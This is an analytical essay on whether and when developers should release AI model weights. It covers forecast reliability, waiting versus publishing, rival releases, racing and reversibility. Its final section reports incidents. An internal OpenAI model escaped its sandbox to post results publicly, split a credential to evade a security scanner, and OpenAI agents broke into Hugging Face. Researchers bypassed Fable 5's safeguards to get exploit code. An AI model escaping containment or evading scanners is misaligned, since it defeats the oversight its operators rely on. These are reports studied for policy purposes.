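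The distinction might explain some very large disagreements. In a Forecasting Research Institute study, a sceptical group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at about 0.1%, and a concerned group put it at 25%, which is 250 times higher. Eight weeks of discussion barely changed this. Lohn shows that both groups could, in principle, have seen exactly the same amount of evidence for catastrophe:

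| | Evidence for (belief) | Evidence against | Ignorance | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.5005 |
| Concerned | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 0.25 | 0.9985 |

The probability here is the evidence for catastrophe divided by all the evidence, for and against. Lohn made up these figures to fit the two probabilities, and he doubts they describe the real groups. The concerned forecasters cited species that had wiped out less intelligent ones, and the sceptics cited how slowly the world usually changes, so the two groups probably differed about the evidence for catastrophe as well.

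Suppose two advisers held these views about *p* in the release example. By expected value, the sceptic would publish, because publishing would be worth 9.93, and the concerned adviser would not, because it would be worth −7.5. If the developer takes plausibility as the top of its range, both views lead it to hold back, so the 250-fold disagreement makes no difference to the now-or-never choice. The developer can also use the figures to decide what to find out next. If the advisers differ mainly in how much they think is unknown, a new trial could narrow their disagreement, but if they read the same trial in opposite ways, they need to debate how to interpret it.

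Lohn's proposal is easy to try. Officials would still ask for probabilities, but they would also ask how strong the evidence is that the harm will occur and how strong the evidence is that it won't. The answers would still be experts' judgements about something very hard to measure. Plausibility is also high whenever little is known, so a developer that acted on plausibility alone would block most new technologies, much as it would under maximin. The three figures describe what someone knows, but they don't determine which decision rule to apply.

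They also do not settle how to combine the opinions of several experts. Lohn considers two experts who are 15% and 20% confident in a catastrophe. The result depends heavily on what their remaining 85% and 80% mean and on the method of combining the two opinions. Dempster's rule discards the part where the experts contradict each other and scales up the rest, while Yager's rule counts the contradiction as ignorance. The last column applies the results to publishing now, again with plausibility as the top of the range.

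| What the remainder means | Method | Belief | Plausibility | Worst-case value of publishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 1 | −60 |
| Evidence against | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 | 7 |
| Evidence against | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 | −12 |

With the same two experts and the same reading of their answers, the developer publishes under Dempster's rule and holds back under Yager's. Lohn acknowledges that such varied results are an important shortcoming, and cautions that belief and plausibility don't always bound a probability when experts conflict. Both rules also assume that the experts have independent evidence. For experts who don't, such as two advisers who have read the same test reports, he suggests logarithmic pooling, which works rather like an average.

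## Should unreliable long-run forecasts be left out of the decision?

A developer can use ranges, regret or plausibility to take account of a forecast it doesn't trust. Some scholars think forecasts of AI catastrophe are too weak to use even in these ways, at least when a government uses them to restrict what people may do. A developer that left out every long-run forecast would have only evidence about short-run effects to help it decide whether to publish a model's weights.

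### The case against using the numbers

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) makes the most detailed case for leaving such forecasts out, focusing on the probability that AI will cause human extinction. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also worked on the marginal-risk test, start from the principle that a state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. The state therefore has to be able to explain any probability it acts on. If two people announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, everyone would ask for their evidence.

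One way to support a probability is to count similar past events, known as a reference class. Car insurers do this with records of similar drivers, and choosing different records might change their estimate by 20%. For extinction from AI, people have suggested using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps estimate how likely people are to build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

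A reliable theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts, and they can estimate how often a catastrophic one occurs from the relation between size and frequency. Researchers have no comparable theory of AI. Some estimates of when human-level AI will arrive assume that it needs about as much computation as a human brain. That assumption is much less reliable than the relation used for asteroids, and it has no bearing on whether people could control such an AI.

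Without past cases or a theory, forecasters have to rely on judgement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%. Participants had months to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

We often trust forecasters who can't explain their reasoning if they have been right before. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this doesn't work for rare disasters. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who also knows it but never gives a figure below 1%, and so overstates the risk of anything rarer. If the two answer separate sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, it takes about 100 million questions before the first forecaster is 95% likely to have the better logarithmic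 score, a standard measure of accuracy.

That number is so large mostly because the forecasters answer different questions, and luck in which questions each one gets can hide a small difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough, or about 1,000 if every event had a true probability below 1%. Habitual exaggeration can therefore be detected in a field with many rare events. The argument still holds for forecasts of human extinction, which it was meant for, because that field doesn't have many such events.

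Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to study it, and the forecasting community overlaps with groups that already worry about extinction. Under the logarithmic score, an unsure forecaster also has a reason to choose the top of their range, because assigning zero probability to something that then happens carries an infinite penalty.

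People can also easily adjust an unscored forecast to support the conclusion they want. In the invented example, a forecast harm of 50 stopped a release at any weight above 0.04. If an opponent claimed a harm of 500 instead, any weight above 0.004 would stop it. Nobody will check the claim for years, so the opponent faces no penalty for exaggerating. Supporters can inflate the benefits just as easily. Leaving both claims out of the decision removes the incentive to exaggerate them.

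Other people reach a similar position by asking for better evidence. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024, he wrote that the state's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Casper and colleagues also quote *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors. It argues that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. This is narrower than a demand for proof before any action, and Bommasani and his co-authors also called for evaluation, monitoring and incident reporting.

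### What a high bar leaves out

A demand for strong evidence gives more weight to risks that are easy to study. Casper and colleagues give the example of bias in language models. Researchers can easily find openly hostile statements about a group, but models trained not to make such statements still describe groups in subtly different ways, which are harder to detect. The available evidence also depends on what companies choose to disclose. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong.

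A good record can also mislead. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it exploded on its tenth launch in 1986, and Casper and colleagues cite those successes as one reason engineers neglected warnings. By the same reasoning as the 3/*n* rule, nine successful flights could not rule out a failure rate as high as 28%.

Tobacco is their best-known precedent, but we can learn little from it about how to treat a forecast with no measurements behind it. By 1954 an American Cancer Society study had found a 52% higher death rate among smokers, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. Governments that waited were ignoring measured harm. The manufacturers stressed uncertainty in public while research they funded privately confirmed the danger, which shows that an industry can misuse demands for proof.

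Climate change is a closer match, because simulations predicted serious damage before anyone had observed it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* counts such modelling as evidence, and points out that we need not watch a nuclear weapon explode to know it would cause great harm. But physics supports both predictions, and Narayanan and Kapoor say AI has no comparable theory.

The early internet is a more useful precedent because the warnings were imprecise. A 1976 article described 339 computer crimes from a single year and urged better security. In 1988 a student released a program, the Morris worm, that infected between 5% and 10% of all connected machines within a day, and he couldn't stop it. By the time the internet became commercial, its weaknesses were built in. People could see, without estimating a probability, that insecure foundations would be hard to replace. Still, the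 same early choices helped produce an enormously valuable open network. We also remember this warning partly because it came true.

These histories explain why the evidence dilemma is hard for policymakers, who may act too early or too late. Bengio and colleagues find good evidence for some risks, such as AI-generated media and attacks on software. For risks from more capable future systems, researchers rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. A rule that accepted only observed harm would therefore be hardest to satisfy for the dangers that have had the least time to appear.

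The dilemma usually concerns a government deciding whether to regulate, but a developer that publishes weights is also acting before the evidence is in.

### What forecasters can say in reply

Someone who refuses to give a probability but calls a danger "negligible" has still made a forecast. It is vaguer than a number because people understand such words very differently. Numbers at least let two people see how much they disagree.

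Long-run forecasts can also help people who disagree work out what would bring their views closer. Suppose a sceptic gives a 0.1% chance that open models will cause a catastrophe by 2040, and a worried colleague gives 10%. Both also predict whether an AI-assisted attack will shut down a national power grid within two years.

| | Sceptic | Worried colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the attack within two years | 1% | 80% |
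| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.1% | 10% |
| Chance of catastrophe if the attack happens | 5% | 11% |
| Chance of catastrophe if it doesn't | 0.05% | 6% |

The attack would multiply the sceptic's estimate by 50 and barely change the colleague's. Two years without an attack would cut the colleague's estimate by two-fifths. Both people have tied the forecast for 2040, which they can't test today, to something they can check soon.

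This is a good answer to the complaint that no evidence could change a forecaster's mind, but a weaker one to the complaint about track records. A forecaster who has been right about near-term AI progress may understand the technology better, but the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no relation between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their beliefs about catastrophe by 2100.

### What a weight of zero assumes

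A developer that leaves out a forecast still has to assume something about the long run. Under the earlier weighting formula, giving the forecast no weight means keeping the long-run effect the developer expected before seeing it. The strict rule, under which the developer publishes whenever the short-run benefit is positive, assumes that this expected effect is zero. If the developer had other reasons to expect a long-run effect of −3 and the short-run benefit were 2, the total would be −1, and the developer should hold back even without a forecast.

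Philosophers have asked when it is reasonable to treat unknown effects as zero. In 2000 James Lenman argued that we know almost nothing about most of an act's consequences, and that this counts against consequentialism, the view that an act is right or wrong because of its consequences. Greaves replied in *Cluelessness* (2016) that some of this ignorance is harmless. She distinguishes simple cases, where our ignorance is the same whichever option we choose, from complex ones, where it isn't.

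Choosing whether to publish on a Tuesday or a Wednesday is a simple case. The day will affect who downloads the model first, and through a long chain of accidents it may affect who is born a century from now. But for every story in which Tuesday leads to disaster, there is an equally plausible story about Wednesday. If *C* stands for each possible distant consequence and *V*(*C*) for its value, the expected difference between the two days is

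∑ [*P*(*C* | Tuesday) − *P*(*C* | Wednesday)] × *V*(*C*).

Each consequence is equally likely whether or not the developer releases the AI, so none of them affects the comparison between the two options. The developer can ignore the distant future here without assuming that it is unimportant.

Choosing whether to publish a model's weights is a complex case, because there are specific reasons on each side and no agreed way to weigh them. Open weights may keep a few companies or governments from controlling AI, and let more people study its risks and build defences. They may also let small groups do damage that only states could do before. These effects differ in kind and may not be equal in size.

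The benefits are as hard to forecast as the harms. In a later essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that limiting powerful AI to a few suppliers would concentrate the market and create single points of failure. They compare this with the worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s because so many computers ran the same software. This is plausible, but one very popular open model could create the same weakness. Publishing weights might also do little to spread power if only a few companies could afford the computers to run the best models. Nobody has a record of earlier releases from which to estimate any of these effects, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the benefits lost through restrictions can't be reliably quantified.

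Suppose forecasts put the long-run benefit of a release at 40 and the long-run harm at 50, and the short-run benefit is 2. If *a* is the developer's trust in the first forecast and *b* its trust in the second, publishing is worth

2 + 40*a* − 50*b*.

With both weights at 0.1, the total is 1 and the developer publishes. If the weight on the benefits falls to 0.05, the total is −1 and the developer does not publish. Both forecasts deserve little weight in each case, but the decision depends on how their weights compare. Setting both weights to zero gives 2, the same as assuming that the two effects cancel exactly. Setting only *b* to zero, because the harms are "speculative", gives 6, three times the value based on short-run evidence alone.

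*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes. If so, the developer may not be entitled to assume that unknown effects cancel out, even in cases that look simple. This would further weaken the assumption behind a weight of zero, but it wouldn't show whether the long-run effects are good or bad overall.

### Whether open releases pass a test of robustness

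*AI as Normal Technology* avoids probabilities by looking for policies that would help, or at least do no harm, even if its main assumptions prove wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread gradually, as earlier general-purpose technologies did, but they want policies that people with other expectations could also accept. They call these "no regret" policies, which include better early-warning systems, research on risks, and protection for whistleblowers.

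They do not put open model releases in that group. They expect open releases to make society more resilient if AI remains a normal technology, but acknowledge that the same releases might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They recommend pursuing such policies cautiously while preparing to change course. But changing course would not affect models already published, so by this test openly releasing the most capable models relies on one view of the future being right.

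Their case against restrictions also depends on long-run forecasts. The 2024 essay predicts that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and *AI as Normal Technology* argues that most attempts to limit access make AI risks worse in the long run. A reader of the 2024 essay asked how Narayanan and Kapoor could be confident about this if the future is so hard to predict. The reader accepted that policies should help even if the risk is negligible, but thought they should also help if it is high, which seems right. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that they have given reasons for their prediction, but many people who predict catastrophe have given reasons too.

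### Who has to justify what

The two camps disagree less about releases than a reader would expect from the titles of their papers. Narayanan and Kapoor object to using extinction forecasts in public policy, but say they may help companies and other private decision-makers. A developer that keeps its own weights private because of a long-run forecast isn't limiting anyone's freedom in the way a state does, so their principle about government doesn't apply.

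Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation from process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do, for example by banning the publication of weights. Process regulation governs how they do it, for example by requiring them to register a model, assess its risks or bring in outside testers. Casper and colleagues accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason, though not always a decisive one, to postpone substantive rules. But they think it is a reason to adopt process rules rather than postpone them, because those rules produce the missing evidence.

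Narayanan and Kapoor also favour transparency and incident reporting, so bans account for much of the remaining dispute. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), they don't rule out precaution, but they want a stronger justification when a rule acts on harms that haven't occurred, burdens people who aren't directly responsible, or bypasses normal government. A restriction on open weights would meet the first two conditions, because it would act before an attack and burden the developer rather than the attacker.

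They have their own historical precedent. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software because it feared that criminals would use it to hide their messages, and it opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials later rolled back the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. This is a fair warning about restrictions based on fear of misuse. But like tobacco, it is a single case that one side has chosen, and neither case shows how often predicted harms occur.

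The remaining disagreement is about who must justify their choice. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden on whoever wants to restrict AI, because restrictions limit freedom. They therefore examine why forecasts might be too high, but not why they might be too low. This is defensible when a government proposes a ban, but harder to defend when a developer is deciding whether to publish, because a release also imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it. Those people could reasonably ask the developer to justify exposing them.

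Process rules ease this conflict only if they apply before release. An outside assessment that comes after release, as with GLM-5.3, can inform only the next decision. Requiring an assessment before release would briefly delay every developer, but it wouldn't require anyone to accept a forecast for 2040.

### Three ways to use a forecast

Narayanan and Kapoor object mostly to single probabilities. A figure such as 3% looks like a measurement even when it is the middle of many guesses, and people interpret it in very different ways. They mention that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, puzzled experts by calling herself a techno-optimist while estimating a 15% chance of AI doom. If a developer multiplies such a figure by a very large loss, the result depends almost entirely on the guess.

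A range is more honest about the guess and can still settle the decision. In the release example, a benign model gains 10. The table asks whether to publish now or never, and borrows the AI experts' range of 0.25% to 12% only to show how a very wide range works. (Those experts were estimating extinction, and nobody has made such an estimate for one release.)

| Loss if the model proves harmful | Publish if the chance of harm is below | What the range of 0.25% to 12% implies |
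|---|---|---|
| 60 | 14% | Publish |
| 600 | 1.6% | No clear answer |
| 6,000 | 0.17% | Hold back |

The highest probability in the range is 48 times the lowest, but in the first and last rows every estimate in the range leads to the same choice. Unreliable probabilities affect the decision only when the range includes the probability at which the choice changes. But the size of the loss can be as uncertain as its probability, and then the developer may not know which row applies.

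A forecast needs the least reliability when it is used only to show that a harm is possible and would be permanent. Companies have already acted on a possibility without estimating its probability. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. But the possibility of harm alone can't justify withholding a model forever, because that standard, like maximin, would block nearly every new product. Withholding a model could also cause permanent harm, such as a few companies gaining irreversible control of AI.

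The possibility of harm can justify precautions that are a small burden compared with that harm, such as further testing, or a hosted release while testing continues. A developer that plans to publish a model's weights has to take such precautions first, because users can remove safeguards once they have the weights.

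## Does holding back help if other developers release anyway?

A developer that waits before publishing a model's weights keeps its own choice open, but it can't stop anyone else from publishing. In the two-period release example, waiting was worth 4.5 and publishing at once was worth 3. That assumed a harmful model would stay private as long as the developer withheld it. Now suppose a rival may publish an equivalent model towards the end of the wait, and let *s* stand for the chance that it does. If the models are harmful, which has a probability of 0.1, the loss of 60 then happens anyway. Waiting is therefore worth

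4.5 − 6*s*,

which is more than 3 only when *s* is below 1/4.

The option value of waiting was 1.5 with no rival, and it disappears when *s* reaches 1/4. If the rival is certain to publish, a developer that waits gives up the first period's benefits and gains nothing in return. An option is valuable only to someone who can keep it open. The sole owner of a forest can decide to leave the trees standing, but if ten firms each have the right to clear it, they can keep that option open only if all of them hold back. The same is true of all the developers able to publish an equivalent model.

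The formula also assumes that a harmful model does as much damage if it appears later. If defenders can use the wait to prevent a share *d* of the loss, waiting is worth 4.5 − 6(1 − *d*)*s*. If they can prevent half the loss, the developer should wait when *s* is below 1/2. If they can prevent more than three-quarters, waiting is better even when the rival is certain to publish.

### How long a lead lasts

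Most of the available figures compare open models with closed ones, which shows roughly how long a company can keep a new ability out of general circulation by keeping the model on its own servers. Epoch AI found that open models lagged closed ones by an average of four months between January and late May 2026, up from three months in its previous estimate. Its test was lenient, because an open model counted as caught up if it came out ahead in just 5% of resampled comparisons. Requiring an outright higher score lengthens the lag to six months. The true gap may be larger still, since open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and the leading closed laboratories don't always release their best models.

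AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July 2026 that open models were four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched closed models from four months earlier on short tasks. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, it got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI warned that this lag doesn't predict how soon open models will match the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. It also warned against drawing conclusions about other abilities, so a developer worried about biology can't rely on the hacking figure.

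Later estimates are in a similar range. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months in visual and spatial reasoning in September and six to seven months in hacking in October. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days open models took to match scores that closed models had already achieved. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the lag could grow to nine months for Chinese models because of tighter American controls on chips and stronger defences against distillation (training a model on another model's outputs).

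All these figures measure how long ago closed models were as capable as open models are now. Open models could take more or less time than that to match today's closed models.

For a developer that publishes weights, the relevant rival is often another open developer, which may be much closer. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest hacking ability of any open model when it came out. Kimi K3, whose weights were due by July 27, scored higher on Z.ai's ExploitBench comparison. By that measure, Z.ai would have delayed public access to an open model of GLM-5.2's strength by less than two months if it had withheld the model.

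In the example, *s* could be small for a closed laboratory that waits a few weeks, but it approaches 1 for almost anyone who waits several years. A single developer that waits long enough to learn about slow social harms will therefore probably find that somebody else has already published.

### What defenders can do in a few months

AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time for defenders who have access to the best closed systems. Preparation time is well suited to software because people can find and repair many flaws within months. Project Glasswing gave defenders such a head start.

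But fixes help only once they reach users. In an October 2026 report, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could build working one-click attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each, by studying security fixes that the developers had published but not yet shipped. A published fix shows attackers where the flaw is, so defenders who use a lead to find thousands of flaws also need to deliver the fixes faster.

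An Astral Codex Ten essay is more optimistic about the lead, predicting that closed models will stay about six months ahead. It argues that if these models are trustworthy, they could use that time to warn people about dangerous open models and help them prepare. But it acknowledges that nobody currently knows how to make AI reliably share human aims.

Nobody has measured *d*, the share of harm that a delay would let defenders prevent. It is probably largest for software flaws and smaller for biological weapons, since new vaccines and stockpiles can take years. It may be close to zero for a social harm that nobody has identified yet.

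### Ten careful developers and one mistake

A careful developer can still release a harmful system. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group in which any member can take an action that affects everyone. It shows that if each member relies on its own judgement, the group acts more often than it should, even when every member cares only about the common good, because the most optimistic member decides for them all. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) compares this to an auction, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's worth.

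Suppose ten developers could each publish the same harmful model, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one publishes is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40.

With three developers it would be 14%, and with fifty it would be 92%.

A careful developer has less reason to wait when it expects a rival to make this mistake. A rival's release changes the value of waiting only if the models are harmful, so the *s* in the earlier formula is the chance that at least one rival makes the mistake. With five such rivals, *s* is about 23% and the developer should wait, but with six it is about 26% and publishing at once is slightly better.

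Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, which discourages members from acting alone, and discuss three ways to apply it. Effective Altruism Concepts, a reference site, lists similar remedies: deciding as a group, deliberating with others before acting, and deferring to what others believe or do. If at least two of the ten developers had to judge the model safe before anyone published, the group's error rate would fall from 40% to about 9%. Requiring three would lower it to about 1%. Without an agreement, each developer would have to cut its own error rate from 5% to about 0.5% to bring the group's down to 5%.

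Giving every developer a veto could instead block too many safe models. If each of ten developers independently had a 5% chance of wrongly judging a safe model harmful, at least one would block it about 40% of the time.

The 40% figure also depends on the developers making independent mistakes, which is unlikely if they run similar tests and read the same reports. If they always made the same mistakes, the chance of a harmful release would be only 5%. But asking a second developer would then be useless, because they would all misjudge the same models. A second opinion is most useful when it comes from someone who tests the model differently.

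Other critics think that acting alone usually does good. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support conformity. Armstrong accepts their argument but notes that market economies rely on people pursuing ideas that most others consider worthless. Later checks also catch many errors. For example, a chemist can reasonably send a promising malaria drug to trials despite possible side effects, because the trials are meant to find them.

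The public benefits of openness weaken the result further. A company that gives a model away captures only part of the benefit, so self-interest may lead it to withhold some models it should publish. This could offset the curse for ordinary models. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare extreme harms, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and that future AI involves all three. Published weights also lack the later stage at which someone could stop the chemist's product.

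### How "someone else will do it" comes true

Two developers who care only about the common good can still both publish when they would prefer that both wait. Suppose each thinks there is a 30% chance that the other will publish during the wait. That risk lowers the value of waiting by 1.8, from 4.5 to 2.7. Publishing at once is worth 3, so both do it, and each turns out to have been right to worry about the other. They could get the full 4.5 if each promised to wait and believed the other's promise.

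Competition makes the promise harder to keep. Suppose the first developer to publish also gains customers and reputation worth 4, or each gains 2 if they publish at the same time. The table shows the value for society plus developer A's gain, assuming that two equivalent releases do no more good or harm than one.

| | B waits | B publishes now |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 6.5 | 3 |
| A publishes now | 7 | 5 |

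A gains by publishing whether or not B publishes, and the same is true of B. So both publish and get 5 each, when they could have had 6.5 each by waiting. Each would benefit from breaking a promise to wait, so they need an enforceable rule.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the same pressure on the speed of development. In the model, several laboratories each decide how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Going slower leaves more time for safety research but lowers a laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys what all of them have at stake.

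The model asks how much one more month of delay must reduce the cumulative hazard, which is the sum of the monthly risks, before a laboratory will accept it. If all *N* laboratories decided together, they would accept a reduction equal to *r*, the monthly rate at which they discount the future. A laboratory deciding alone requires

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π,

where κ is how strongly a head start improves the odds of winning and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. The first term is larger than *r* because each laboratory counts only its own share of the danger it creates. The second is the pull of the prize. In Gan's example, with three laboratories, *r* is 0.25%, κ is 0.075 and π is 0.5. The laboratories would jointly accept a month's delay that cut the hazard by 0.25 percentage points, but each on its own holds out for about 8.3. All three would therefore vote for a delay that cut it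 by 5 points, and none would choose it alone.

If these laboratories race, the most dangerous period of development lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Under the best common rule, the period lasts 69 months and the chance falls to 6%. If only one laboratory slows to the common rule's pace, its rivals slow down a little and the chance falls to 57%, which is about a quarter of the reduction the rule would achieve. If the prize were smaller, rivals might respond to a slight slowdown by speeding up.

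The 75% is again the AI Futures Project's judgement, not a measurement. Gan also assumed how fast laboratories race and set κ to produce that speed. If the starting figure is 25% instead, the common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe to about 4%, so the rule still reduces the risk, but the size of the reduction changes a good deal.

The model also contains an argument for openness. If every laboratory published its research findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. But Gan notes that real releases come late, that companies keep some research private, and that foreign rivals can read whatever they publish. Publishing a finished AI system's weights after months of private work wouldn't remove the head start. The model also covers only loss of control over AI, not misuse by people who download it.

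### What the argument requires of a developer and a government

"Others will release anyway" is a forecast that people can check within months, so a developer relying on it should have to support it with evidence. The developer should name the likely rival, the dangerous ability and the expected date, and show that the rival's model would be as cheap and easy to use as its own, since models with similar abilities can differ widely in cost. AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5 on short hacking tasks, but on tasks that both always solved, DeepSeek's model cost $0.28 per task, compared with $12.50 for Claude.

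The developer can also reduce what is lost by waiting. If it hosts the model during the wait, delivers half the benefits and can shut a harmful model down in time, waiting is worth 6.75 − 6*s*. The developer should then wait unless the chance of a rival release is above 62.5%, compared with 25% without these measures. Because its own mistake could decide the outcome for everybody, it should also get a second judgement before publishing, from people who don't rely on its tests.

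A government has less reason to accept the excuse that others will release anyway, because it can bind many developers at once. If a rule reliably stopped eight of the ten developers in the example from publishing the harmful model, the chance that one of the other two would publish it by mistake would be about 10%, which is low enough to make waiting worthwhile. The risk would be higher if the two developers beyond the government's reach were the most likely to publish. An American rule would face this problem, because most of the capable open models come from China.

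In a companion paper on risk ceilings, Gan treats a foreign rival as a limit on how long a government can wait. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead, and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. A government that demands several years of evidence would therefore need its rival to agree to hold back too. Hedlin argues that such an agreement would be easier to reach if both countries had leading open models, because their commitments would be comparable. That may be true, but it would mean publishing more powerful models now, which can't be undone, in the hope of later restraint that either country could abandon.

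Voluntary safety checks don't remove the incentive to race. On September 29, 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls and outside audits but sets no limit on speed. In Gan's model, if every laboratory raised safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the laboratories would respond by racing faster, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to about 54%.

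Governments can at least provide the independent second judgement before a model's weights are released. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes the weights as still due for release, so UK AISI and CAISI appear to have finished their first tests while Moonshot AI could still have kept the weights private.

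## How should the evidence required depend on reversibility?

An outside test before publication, such as the government test of Kimi K3, needs a pass mark, and how high to set it depends on how bad a mistake would be. The two-period release example shows how much more evidence a developer should need to publish a model's weights than to host the model.

### A pass mark that depends on the loss

In the example, a benign model gains 5 in each of two periods, and waiting one period reveals whether the model is benign or harmful. Let *L* be the loss if the developer releases a harmful model now. Releasing now is worth 10(1 − *p*) − *Lp*, and waiting is worth 5(1 − *p*). Releasing now is therefore better when

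*p* < 5 / (5 + *L*).

For published weights *L* is 60, which gives the earlier limit of 1/13, or about 8%. If the developer instead hosts the model, notices the harm during the first period and withdraws the model at a loss of 6, the limit rises to 5/11, or about 45%. A model with a 20% chance of being harmful would then be fit to host but not to publish.

The limit also determines how good a safety test has to be. Suppose the developer initially thinks the model is equally likely to be harmful or benign, and uses a test that benign models always pass. The last column shows the share of harmful models the test must catch for a pass to justify release.

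| Loss if the model is harmful | Release now if the chance of harm is below | Share of harmful models the test must catch |
|---|---|---|
| 6 (prompt withdrawal) | 45% | 17% |
| 30 (late withdrawal) | 14% | 83% |
| 60 (no withdrawal) | 8% | 92% |

These figures are illustrative, not estimates for any real model, but the pattern is more general. Expressed as odds, the limit is 5 to *L*, so if the loss is ten times as large, the evidence must favour "benign" over "harmful" by a factor ten times as large.

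Withdrawal helps only if somebody notices the harm in time. If the chance of that is *d*, the average loss is 60 − 54*d* and the limit becomes

*p* < 5 / (65 − 54*d*).

The limit is about 30% when *d* is 0.9, 13% when *d* is 0.5, and 1/13 (about 8%) again when *d* is zero. A developer that hosts a model without monitoring it should therefore meet the same standard as one that publishes its model.

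### Two withdrawals in 2026

OpenAI paused a model that only its own staff were using. The model could work alone for very long periods, and it kept trying when it met restrictions that had made earlier models give up. In one experiment described in OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the model was supposed to post the results only on Slack, the company's internal chat. It spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and posted the results publicly on GitHub. In another task, it split a login credential into two pieces so that a security scanner would not recognise it.

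OpenAI's existing tests had not caught this behaviour. The company paused access, turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions for longer, and added a monitor that reviews a whole session and can stop it. When OpenAI replayed some earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged the rest to be minor. It then restored limited access. OpenAI did not say how long the pause lasted, but by July 20 the model had been back in use for several weeks.

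The pause did not undo everything. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub post, but others working on the same problem had already read it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. The post leaked a harmless training method, but if the model's weights had been public, OpenAI could not have paused the copies or made anyone run them with the monitor. Restricting a model to internal use doesn't guarantee that losses will be small, as OpenAI's agents showed when they broke into Hugging Face.

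Anthropic shut down Claude Fable 5, which was already on public sale, because of a government order issued on June 12, three days after the model's release. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) traces the order to an urgent report from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. Amazon's researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited a flaw.

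Access returned in steps. On June 26 the government cleared Mythos 5, the less restricted version, for a group of American companies and federal agencies. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the group at more than 100. Fable 5 came back on July 1, 19 days after the shutdown. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a new safety filter blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that Anthropic also agreed to look for security risks, help write standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government.

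If Anthropic had published the weights, it could not have suspended the copies or added the filter to them. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model except for their safeguards, so anyone who removed the safeguards from a copy of Fable 5 might have obtained the hacking ability that Anthropic had reserved for trusted defenders.

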